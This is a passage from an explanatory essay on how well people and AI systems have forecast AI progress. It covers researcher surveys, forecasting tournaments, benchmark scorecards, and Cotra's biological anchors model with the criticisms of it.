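| Write an essay for a high-school history class | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best players of the video game *Angry Birds* | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
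| Prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal | 2066 | 2037 | Not by 2023 |

The 2016 respondents' forecasts look very good: Alexander counted six milestones that they had expected too early and six that they had expected too late, and only *Angry Birds* fell outside their confidence range. The 2022 respondents' forecasts look very poor, because nine milestones arrived earlier than they expected and none arrived later.

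This contrast is partly due to when Alexander did the grading. None of the median dates from the 2022 survey fell before 2024, so any milestone reached by 2023 had to be early. Still, eight of the nine came so early that respondents had given them less than a 10% chance of being reached by then. With 32 milestones, about three such surprises would be normal. But the eight weren't independent, because ChatGPT achieved five of the nine milestones at once, three months after the survey, when respondents had expected those five to take between four and ten years.

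Three of the nine milestones had already happened when the survey went out. The poker program Pluribus had beaten top players in 2019, but respondents in 2022 expected this to happen in 2027, so they were wrong about what existing systems could do. Some may have assumed that the survey covered only unsolved problems, but this can't explain their answers about the ChatGPT milestones.

Alexander suspects that the 2016 respondents were lucky. In both surveys, people put easy-sounding tasks about three years away, medium ones five to ten years away and hard ones about fifty. If people always say "six years" to mean "difficult but possible", they will look prescient in some years and foolish in others. The surveys were six years apart, and the median milestone date moved three years later, about half the shift expected if respondents always gave the same number of years.

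Grading the answers is also difficult. Alexander marked two milestones, transcribing speech and building a 3D scene from a video, as achieved when he scored the 2016 answers but as not achieved when he scored the 2022 ones. The survey also counted a milestone as feasible if a leading lab could reach it within a year by choosing to. Early successes are therefore much easier to score than apparent misses, which may only mean that nobody tried. No lab has much reason to spend a year on *Angry Birds*, for example.

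### The unsolved mathematics problem

The largest known forecasting error, by far, is in mathematics. One milestone was solving a long-standing open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million reward. In 2023 respondents expected this to take 27 years, until about 2050. They expected a machine to be able to wire a new house ten years before that. After a year of rapid progress, more than 1,000 researchers answered the next survey in December 2024. Their median was slightly later, about 2054, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

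The Washington Post reported that in May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that had been open for 80 years. In September AI solved the Millennium Prize Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. Todd writes that by October AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems. The milestone therefore arrived less than two years after the survey and about 28 years before its median date.

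Hardly anyone called an early solution likely, though a median of 2054 doesn't rule out 2026, and some respondents may have given an early solution a fair chance. Todd, who expected faster progress than most forecasters, put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%, which gives a Brier score of 0.86. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, did predict an early solution, and Gary Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy".

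Other groups forecast slightly different events. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. That has now happened. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed mathematics journal to publish the proof. In June 2026, the median forecast among its 17 forecasters was December 2035. Under those rules, a proof from September 2026 doesn't count until a journal publishes it, so the same proof can settle one question years before the other.

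Forecasters do better over short periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that predictions of AI's 2025 scores on particular benchmarks were mostly close.

The mathematics forecast was decades too late, but the 2047 date for HLMI may not be, because errors about mathematics might not carry over to every task. HLMI includes physical work, and respondents in 2016 were too optimistic about folding laundry. Still, the mathematics error removes most of the reason for treating the HLMI date as an expert estimate, because researchers ought to know more about what AI can do in mathematics than about what it will do to the whole economy.

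### How anyone would know that AGI had arrived

A forecast of AGI also needs resolution criteria, and the existing definitions differ in how easy they would be to apply.

| Milestone | What the AI must do | How anyone could tell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HLMI | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | One task that people still do better shows it hasn't arrived, but nobody can check every task |
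| Human-level machine intelligence, in the 2019 survey | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median person paid to do them | Agree on a list of tasks and how to count them, then test |
| Metaculus's weaker AGI question | Pass the SAT (a US college entrance exam), interpret ambiguous sentences, play video games, pass a Turing test and explain its choices | Judges run the tests |
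| Metaculus's stronger AGI question | Answer expert questions on any subject, pass programming interviews, assemble a Lego set, pass a Turing test and explain its choices | Judges run the tests |
| Automated Coder | Be worth more to the leading AI company than its human software engineers | Find out which the company would rather give up |

The claim that HLMI has arrived covers every task, so a single counterexample would refute it, but it can't be confirmed by checking tasks one at a time. In practice, people would probably stop arguing about it long before anyone had checked them all.

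The Metaculus questions, which Alexander described as they stood in 2023, avoid this by replacing general intelligence with a short list of tests. But a system could pass every test and still be unable to do most jobs. It could also fail for a reason that has little to do with its usefulness. For example, both questions require the AI to explain its choices to the judges. In the 2023 survey, only 20% of researchers thought it more likely than not that users in 2028 would be able to learn an AI's true reasons for a choice. The judges would have to decide whether to accept a fluent explanation that may be false.

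According to Sarma and colleagues, forecasts based on thresholds like these had moved from about 50 years away to about five by 2025, even where the criteria involve robotics. This shift is bigger than the surveys' move from 2060 to 2047, but the two aren't directly comparable because the thresholds are easier targets.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines its milestones by what a company would choose. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say that an Automated Coder exists when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) similarly define a Superhuman AI Researcher as existing when a company would rather rely on it alone than have the world's best human researchers working without AI.

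These definitions allow for an AI that is worse than people at some things and far better at others, which is realistic. They also measure something that companies care about. But companies are unlikely to have to choose between people and AI, because they can use both. Outsiders would have to rely on what managers think they would choose, and managers have commercial reasons to give one answer or the other.

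### Claims that AGI already exists

Some people think AGI is already here. In October 2023 the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in the magazine *Noema* that the leading language models of the time were AGI. They considered the models general because a single one could handle many subjects, languages and kinds of task, including some that its makers hadn't planned for. They accepted that the models had serious flaws and compared them to the first general-purpose electronic computers, which were also crude.

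This claim is about present systems, so it can be tested now, but the result depends almost entirely on the definition of AGI. There is a good case that the models of 2023 were AGI if the term means a system that can attempt a very wide range of tasks on request, but they clearly were not if it means HLMI, because people still did many tasks better. Two people who accept different definitions could agree about every answer GPT-4 would give and still disagree about whether it was AGI.

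Sarma and colleagues use a definition between these two, similar to the one in OpenAI's founding charter. They count a system as AGI if it can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of fields. Under this definition, people can disagree about the facts as well as about what AGI means. Todd reported in October 2026 that AI had not yet had large effects on economic output or employment, which is some evidence that current systems fall short. But the definition concerns what a system can do, and businesses may be slow to adopt a system that can already do the work. Testing current models on a representative sample of paid jobs would provide better evidence than the employment figures or a list of impressive results.

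Replacing "AGI" with a definition will settle only some of these arguments. Sarma and colleagues found that people who have similar training, work in the same organisations and see the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines, even when they agree on what the term means.

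## Forecasting tournaments and the track records they produce

A forecasting tournament pays participants for accuracy, gives them months to study and argue about the questions, and scores their answers as the questions resolve. Surveys of AI researchers ask for only a few numbers and don't reward accuracy. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, used the tournament format to forecast threats to humanity such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI.

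It had 169 participants. Of these, 89 were superforecasters, people chosen for unusually accurate results in earlier tournaments, and 80 were experts, including 32 on AI. (A summary that the institute wrote with Rose Hadshar reverses the two totals, but its tables show 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, so there must have been more than 80.)

### Four months of argument

Participants first forecast alone, then in teams of their own kind, and later in mixed teams, revising their forecasts as they went. Prizes went to accurate forecasters and to those who explained their forecasts well.

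Paying for accuracy doesn't work for questions about 2100, because few people will wait that long for a prize and nobody could collect one for correctly predicting human extinction. For years after 2030, the organisers therefore used *reciprocal scoring*, in which participants also predict one another's forecasts and earn points for coming close. Hadshar points out that superforecasters did better at this only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Superforecasters are a fairly small group and often discuss forecasts together, so their scores may reflect familiarity with one another more than insight about 2100.

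The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, which the organisers defined as a population below 5,000. The median AI expert gave 3%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the median was 2.13% among superforecasters and 12% among experts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group had materially changed the other's views after four months of discussion.

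The format may have been partly responsible. The two groups met only after months of work, when some participants were losing interest, and about half of the experts dropped out. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was unusually worried about AI. He thought the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions. He also hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, though each participant met only a fraction of the others.

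Waiting won't do much to settle the disagreement either. If AI has not caused human extinction by 2100, the likelihood ratio in favour of the superforecasters will be 99.62/97, or about 1.03.

### The first 38 results

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI results that later occurred. These include results on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and QuALITY, a test of understanding long passages.

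| Result | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both the superforecasters and the experts underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The experts' forecast for the Olympiad was close to the 8% that Christiano had given.

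The four results are not independent, even once we know which group's view is right, because a general improvement in language models produced all of them. Multiplying their likelihood ratios would therefore overstate the evidence. The ratios range from about 2.2 to 3.7, and their product is about 65, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better. If one surprise explains all four results, the evidence is closer to a single ratio of 2 to 4.

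The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology, where both groups were too optimistic. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The experts had also expected faster progress than the superforecasters on AI, where that made their forecasts more accurate.

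The groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The best and worst groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not a statistically significant difference. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

Individual participants did not beat two simple methods, though: assuming that nothing will change, and extending the current trend. These methods did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median didn't clearly beat the trend line. So the tournament mostly rewarded knowing the recent numbers and staying close to them. That habit is useful, but it doesn't help much with an event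 like AGI, which has no past frequency and no agreed trend to extend.

### Accuracy now and beliefs about 2100

The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their beliefs about long-term risks, and none was statistically significant. The organisers had hoped that short-term scores would show whose long-term forecasts to trust. If the most accurate forecasters had all thought AI was dangerous, or all thought it was safe, that would have been a reason to move towards their view.

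The correlations compare forecasters' short-term accuracy with their beliefs about 2100. Good short-term forecasters disagree about 2100 much as bad ones do, so selecting the most accurate doesn't settle which long-term forecast to believe. The data can't show whether forecasting skill carries over to distant events, because testing that would require scores for long-term accuracy, which won't exist for decades.

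The tournament might also have missed a real relationship. When scores depend partly on luck, they weaken any correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

*Reliability* is the share of the differences between people's scores that comes from skill. If it were a quarter, an invented but reasonable figure for 38 questions, many of them related, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.15. That is about the smallest correlation that a sample of 169 people can distinguish from zero. The participants were also an unusually able group with similar scores, which makes differences in skill harder to detect. A score that combines questions on bioweapons, hydrogen prices and AI benchmarks is also a poor measure of judgement about AI.

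A larger sample would have helped with these problems, but not with the choice of questions. Astral Codex Ten quotes the organisers as finding that people who feared AI and people who didn't differed little or not at all in the benchmark scores they expected by 2030. The likelihood ratio for those scores is therefore close to 1, so the results will do little to show which group is right, however many people take part.

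Karger and colleagues suggest a psychological reason for this pattern. The people most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and they overestimated how worried other participants were. The researchers think this fits people who look for confirming evidence when the outcome is unlikely to embarrass them.

Another explanation is that the two sides mostly agree about the next few years and disagree about what AGI would do once it existed. A follow-up survey reported by Hadshar gives this some support. When participants assumed that AGI would exist by 2070, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. The assumption narrowed the gap only from about ninefold to sixfold. Only about twenty experts answered, and both explanations could be true. But if the second is even partly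 right, no benchmark result from 2024 could have resolved much of the disagreement.

The Forecasting Research Institute has since tried choosing questions differently. In a later project, it brought together 22 people who disagreed even more strongly. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. The two groups worked together to find questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their beliefs the most, which amounts to deliberately searching for high likelihood ratios.

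One question from the original tournament does separate the groups, at least on timing. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and the experts gave 9%. If he does, the evidence will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91.

### Benchmarks, revenue and public concern

*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed 69 resolved questions from a set that the funder Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Across all the questions, there was no bias in either direction. However, some of the measures had little to do with AI. One was a ranking of supercomputers, and some of the top machines didn't contain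 the graphics chips that AI training relies on.

The website AI Digest ran a survey asking people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. It drew 421 respondents, mainly through social media and the site's newsletter. They expected rapid progress, and half thought that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI analysed their answers.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
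| --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human expert baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, security competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
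| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

Many respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. For the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of the ranges did, which is fairly good calibration, but for revenue only 58% did. Respondents who explained their revenue forecasts often assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold. The group underestimated AI revenue even though it expected more from AI than almost anyone. It also greatly overestimated how much the public would worry about AI.

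The survey also repeated the tournament's central finding on a smaller scale. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted benchmark scores no more accurately than those who expected them later. Epoch AI notes that a person can expect scores to rise and still think AGI is distant if they doubt that the benchmarks measure what matters.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which has put questions to AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public since 2025. It plans to continue the monthly rounds through 2028, which should produce enough results to compare schools of thought. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* attributes about half of the variation in experts' forecasts to disagreement between them and half to each expert's own uncertainty. Nearly all the panel's forecasts were for much slower progress than company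 leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence imply.

In the summer of 2026, the panel again answered one of its original questions, about AI's effect on society by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes this as the first such repeat. Repeating a question can show who changes their mind after a surprise, which a single survey can't.

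The panel has also had problems with questions that cannot be resolved. One asked members to predict how people would later judge the situation. Readers complained that the Forecasting Research Institute had reported the answers as something else, and commenters on its *Introducing LEAP* thanked it for correcting the report.

### Todd's scorecard

Todd joined the panel in August 2025. In October 2026, Todd compared the panel's forecasts, including Todd's own, with what had happened. Todd concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most, that AI experts had done better but had still expected progress to be too slow, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Readers who assumed that anything the leaders promised within six months would take six to eighteen months would have predicted events quite well.

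| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Who made it | What had happened by October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 32% on FrontierMath | Todd | 94% by September |
| 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| A time horizon of 3 hours at 80% success | Most forecasters | Reached in April |
| A time horizon of 6 hours at 80% success | Todd | On track |
| $90 billion in annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $100 billion by July |
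| $225 billion in annualised revenue for leading AI companies | Todd | Possibly too high |

Todd gives two main reasons for the low benchmark forecasts. Progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd had guessed that future progress would fall about halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd had also mistakenly expected scores to keep rising by the same number of points. Early in a benchmark, scores tend to multiply, so a model that has gone from 2% to 4% is more likely to go from 10% to 20% next time than to 12%.

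The main finding, that almost everyone underestimated AI, depends on whose forecasts one counts. Months before Todd joined the panel, the AI Digest respondents correctly gave a median forecast of 40% for FrontierMath at the end of 2025. Todd's forecast for the end of 2026 was lower than that, and most of the panel's were lower still. The difference between the two groups may be partly luck, but it shows that the information needed for a good forecast was available.

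The errors in the table are also related. Better reasoning models raise scores in mathematics and programming, lengthen time horizons and bring in revenue. If *n* forecasting errors have an average correlation of *r* with each other, then as evidence of a general bias they are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent errors. Ten errors with a correlation of 0.5 are worth fewer than two. If progress had stalled in 2025, many of these forecasts would have been too high together, and someone could have written an equally confident article about hype.

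AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite verdict for the same period because it uses different forecasts, what it calls the "loudest" public predictions. Five had been settled by September 2026, and only the one about an Olympiad gold medal had come true. The other four were too optimistic, including predictions that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and would be smarter than any human by the end of that year.

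Both scorecards can be accurate. Bold predictions by famous people attract attention because they are extreme, so a collection of them will include many that turn out to be too early. Todd mostly scored numerical forecasts by people who had no reason to be dramatic. Neither collection is a random sample of what people believed about AI, so neither can support a general claim that AI is overhyped or underhyped.

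### What makes a track record usable

Many people with strong views about AGI have no track record at all. The pseudonymous writer Jotto999 (2022), in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, compares them to a financial pundit who always warns of a recession, never says when, and takes credit whenever the market falls. For a set of forecasts to count as a track record, the post requires them to be:

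- recorded in advance
- clear enough for people to agree on whether the event happened
- stated as numbers or probabilities, so that anyone can check their calibration
- numerous enough to rule out luck and cherry-picking

The post mainly criticises Yudkowsky, who had mocked Metaculus forecasters for changing their minds slowly and predictably but hadn't entered forecasts there himself. He had also claimed to have done better than Robin Hanson in their 2008 debate. The post gives him credit for making bets, but not for his claim about the debate.

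The comments under the post show how hard it is to judge such a debate afterwards. One commenter noted that Hanson expected machines to use CYC, a hand-built database of common-sense facts, well before they could use ordinary human writing. The success of language models has clearly shown that to be wrong. Christiano agreed that Yudkowsky looked better on some questions. But he thought Yudkowsky's idea that a small group might suddenly take over the world with AI looked even less likely than it had in 2008, since AI projects now cost billions of dollars. Both points seem fair, but there is no agreed way to weigh them against each other because neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky said beforehand how much each would count.

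Daniel Kokotajlo, now at the AI Futures Project, wrote that he thought his own AGI forecasts were better than Metaculus's. But he said he had little track record to prove it, and that outsiders could reasonably trust Metaculus instead. A forecaster without a track record may still have good reasons for a forecast, but other people then have to assess those reasons.

Jotto999 argues that people who are well calibrated about AI three years ahead should at least have a better chance of being right about thirty years ahead than people who aren't, even if most of both groups end up guessing. Jotto999 is responding to a common excuse for not keeping score, that short-term questions can't reveal long-term judgement. The tournament neither confirms nor refutes the argument, which justifies only a modest amount of extra trust in forecasters with good short-term records. The tournament's results also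 suggest that even the forecasters with the best records won't all reach the same conclusion about AGI.

The tournament also suggests adding a comparison with a simple baseline to the list, because someone who accurately forecasts many slow-moving quantities may have done no better than a line drawn through past data. People should also publish all the forecasts, since even with four criteria, a hand-picked selection can produce either of the scorecards above.

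### AI systems as forecasters

In 2025 the statistician Nate Silver predicted that AI would take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* described their disagreement that October and reported new results from ForecastBench, the institute's test of AI forecasters. If the trend in those results continued in a straight line, AI would catch up in November 2026.

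Parity came slightly sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters. Cowen's prediction was right, and the trend line was again accurate. The leading system, made by Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. It ranked above the median superforecaster on questions taken from prediction markets, though not by a statistically significant margin. The comparison is weakest on the human side, because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has extrapolated their scores since.

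Results from Metaculus had been less favourable to AI. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that a team of Metaculus' professional forecasters beat a team of the best AI systems in all four quarterly contests from mid-2024 to mid-2025. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that the professionals won again in spring 2026. By November, however, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) could cite the Metaculus Cup as well as ForecastBench as evidence that AI equals or beats top humans on ordinary forecasting questions.

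These contests use questions whose answers nobody knows yet, so a model can't have already seen them. Some earlier claims of parity came from asking models about events that had already happened. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* warns that information about the outcome can leak into such tests in many ways, including through a model's training data or a search result. Telling the model to pretend it doesn't know the outcome doesn't solve the problem.

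Leakage also prevents researchers from building a long-range track record by testing current models on past events. If a model could forecast 2020 using only what was known in 1990, researchers could immediately score it on thousands of thirty-year questions. Current models' training data includes what happened, so this would require a model trained only on older text. Until someone builds a good one, AI forecasters will lack a long-range track record, as people do. ForecastBench ranks a new system after 50 days, but its score doesn't measure how well the system would forecast over decades.

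Conditional questions, which make up much of the debate about AGI, are a separate difficulty. An example is "How likely is a stock market crash if a particular party wins the next election?" In tests about a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did much worse on these than on ordinary questions. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters.

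Even a good conditional forecast may not show what causes what. A bad economy might make a party more likely to win and also make a crash more likely, so crashes would tend to follow the party's victories even if it did nothing to cause the crashes. Nobody can rerun the election to check. The institute is therefore testing AI forecasters on *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens. This measures causal forecasting directly, though skill at predicting a game with fixed rules may not carry over to politics or AI.

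Like people, AI forecasters have difficulty predicting AI. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. AI seems to have solved one in September, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. If the solution holds, that forecast has a Brier score of 0.90. Some of the experts Alexander consulted don't think there is a general problem, and one miss at 5% would be weak evidence of one. But forecasters also underestimated benchmark results in the 2019 Metaculus questions, the 2022 tournament and much of the 2025 panel. Those exercises cover different years and models, so their misses are less likely to be a single surprise counted several times.

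## Ajeya Cotra's forecasts from 2020 to 2026

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, published a 169-page draft report with the whole calculation behind her forecast of transformative AI. Most tournament forecasters give only a number and perhaps a few lines of reasoning. Her median date was around 2050, so nobody can score the forecast yet, but six years of data now bear on its inputs. In January 2026 she tried a much simpler method, listing ten tasks and estimating whether AI would be able to do each one by the end of the year.

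### From brains to a date

Cotra treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible, and the computation behind it as a guide to how much a machine would need. Computation is measured here in *FLOP*, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP. According to Epoch AI's summary of Cotra's report, Cotra asked when an AI project could afford enough computation to train one model whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

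The calculation has five steps:

1. Estimate how fast the brain computes. It has about 10¹⁵ synapses, each passing on roughly one signal a second, so Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* puts the central estimate at 10¹⁵ FLOP a second.
2. Estimate how much computation it would take to train a comparable system with the methods of 2020.
3. Project how quickly better algorithms will reduce that amount.
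4. Project how quickly computation will get cheaper.
5. Project how much someone will be willing to spend, and find the year in which this covers the cost.

The second step is the hardest, because training a system takes far more computation than running it. Cotra used six estimates, called the *biological anchors*, and weighted each by how plausible she found it.

| Anchor | Training takes about as much computation as | FLOP (median) | Weight |
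| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime | A brain performs from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network needs if feedback takes up to 17 minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | A system needs if it has one parameter per byte of the human genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network needs if feedback takes up to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network needs if feedback takes up to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
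| Evolution | All nervous systems have performed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

(Epoch AI's summary swaps the weights for the short and long horizons.) The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is far too low.

The *horizon* is roughly how long it takes to find out whether a change to the system made it better or worse. It is a second for playing a slot machine and may be ten years for starting a company. Nobody knew which horizon a transformative system would need, and Cotra called this the largest source of uncertainty in the model.

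The evolution anchor multiplies 10¹⁶ seconds of evolution by 10²⁰ animals alive at any time and by 10⁵ FLOP per second for each animal, about the rate of a tiny worm's nervous system. Cotra gave the lifetime anchor little weight because its compute requirement was so low that the largest AI systems of the time should already have been getting close.

### A simplified example

Suppose the training requirement in 2020 is 10³³ FLOP. At the 2020 price of about $1 for 10¹⁷ FLOP, that would cost $10 quadrillion, far more than the world economy produces in a year. Cotra expected better algorithms to halve the requirement every two to three years and the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years. She expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion in 2025, and spending to double every two years after that. Taking 2.5 years for both halving times, and counting *t* in years from 2020:

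cost = $10¹⁶ × 2^(−*t*/2.5) × 2^(−*t*/2.5)

spending = $10⁹ × 2^((*t* − 5)/2)

| Year | FLOP needed | Price of 10¹⁷ FLOP | Cost of training | Largest amount anyone will spend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 10³³ | $1 | $10 quadrillion | – |
| 2030 | 6 × 10³¹ | 6 cents | $39 trillion | $5.7 billion |
| 2040 | 4 × 10³⁰ | 0.4 cents | $153 billion | $181 billion |

The two amounts meet just before 2040. Cotra's full model gives a later date because it puts much of its weight on larger requirements. It also limits how far algorithms and prices can improve, and caps spending at 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. It gives a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

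Two years later, Cotra (2022) brought her median forecast for transformative AI forward to about 2040. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* gave a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative and thought it more likely that short-horizon training would be enough. AI had also progressed surprisingly fast.

### Yudkowsky's objection

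Yudkowsky (2021) argued in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that comparisons with biology can't be used to estimate when AGI will arrive. His main historical example was the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1988 that the brain performs 10¹³ operations a second. Moravec expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010 and human-level AI to follow. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

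Under Cotra's model, this forecast failed because Moravec counted the computation needed to run a mind and left out the much larger amount needed to train one. Yudkowsky thought the problem was more basic. In his account, the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Moravec had a graph only for the first, and ignorance of either of the other two is enough to ruin the forecast.

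Yudkowsky also pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts. Nobody concludes that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and computers obviously use energy differently. He thought they would use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation only seems more reasonable because we know less about how it differs.

Cotra's model includes a term for better algorithms, but Yudkowsky objected that new methods do more than reduce the computation needed for what old methods could already do. He argued that if algorithms had become about 50 times more efficient since 2006, researchers should be able to match any AI result of 2021 using 2006 methods and 50 times the computation, and he thought they plainly could not.

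Christiano, who had advised Cotra on the report, responded with figures from chess, which Astral Codex Ten reproduces. Modern algorithms could have won the 1995 computer chess championship with about a fiftieth of the computation the winner used, and modern hardware would have made a far bigger difference. But old algorithms can't realistically reach the standard of 2015 on any amount of hardware. Algorithmic progress therefore looks far larger when measured at the frontier than at a level old methods could already reach. This supports Yudkowsky's point about old methods, and it later mattered a great deal for Cotra's forecast.

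Cotra also gave a broader defence in the report itself, arguing that once a project can afford to train a transformative system by brute force, somebody will probably have built one that way or found a cheaper way. If so, the model gives a rough latest date, and new methods would only make the system arrive sooner. But this assumes that brute force would work, which Yudkowsky doubted. He suspected that a scaled-up version of GPT-3 would stop improving not far above GPT-3's level.

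Yudkowsky was also suspicious of the date itself. Forecasters had for decades been putting AGI about thirty years away, and Cotra's date of 2052 was 32 years away in 2020. A model with this many uncertain inputs could produce almost any date, so its author might unintentionally choose inputs that give a respectable one.

An explicit model at least lets other people see which assumptions produce the date and change them. Cotra published a spreadsheet so that people could do this, and said she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component. Yudkowsky gave few numbers of his own, so there is much less to check.

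People can change the model's assumptions and still miss the weak one. In 2022 Alexander changed several at once, and the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. This made the model look robust, but his changes partly cancelled out because he had assumed faster progress in algorithms and slower progress in hardware and spending. Changing one assumption at a time would have shown how much each affected the median.

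### Which inputs were wrong

*What Happened With Bio Anchors*, which Alexander published on Astral Codex Ten in February 2026, compares the model's inputs with what happened. It relies on a 2025 review by John Crox, who used Epoch AI data to check Tom Davidson's later version of the model. Most of the corrections also apply to Cotra's version.

| Input | Forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Growth in spending on AI training | Rapid growth | Close to the forecast |
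| Fall in the price of computation | Steady fall | Close to the forecast |
| Length of training runs | Left out of the model | A smaller error |
| Gain in algorithmic efficiency | About 30% a year | About 200% a year |
| Growth in effective computation | 3.6-fold a year | 10.7-fold a year |

*Effective computation* is computation adjusted for how efficiently algorithms use it. Getting the spending right was impressive, because in 2020 a $1 billion training run sounded absurd to many people. The error on algorithms was very large. Over a decade, a gain of 30% a year makes algorithms about 14 times more efficient, compared with about 59,000 times for a gain of 200% a year.

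Cotra had based her figure mainly on one study of image recognition. It measured how much computation a program needed to match AlexNet, a system from 2012, and found that the amount had halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers could not yet work on it directly as they had on this narrow test. Later research showed that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Matching AlexNet had become easy, so the study had the same weakness as Christiano's chess comparison at the 1995 level.

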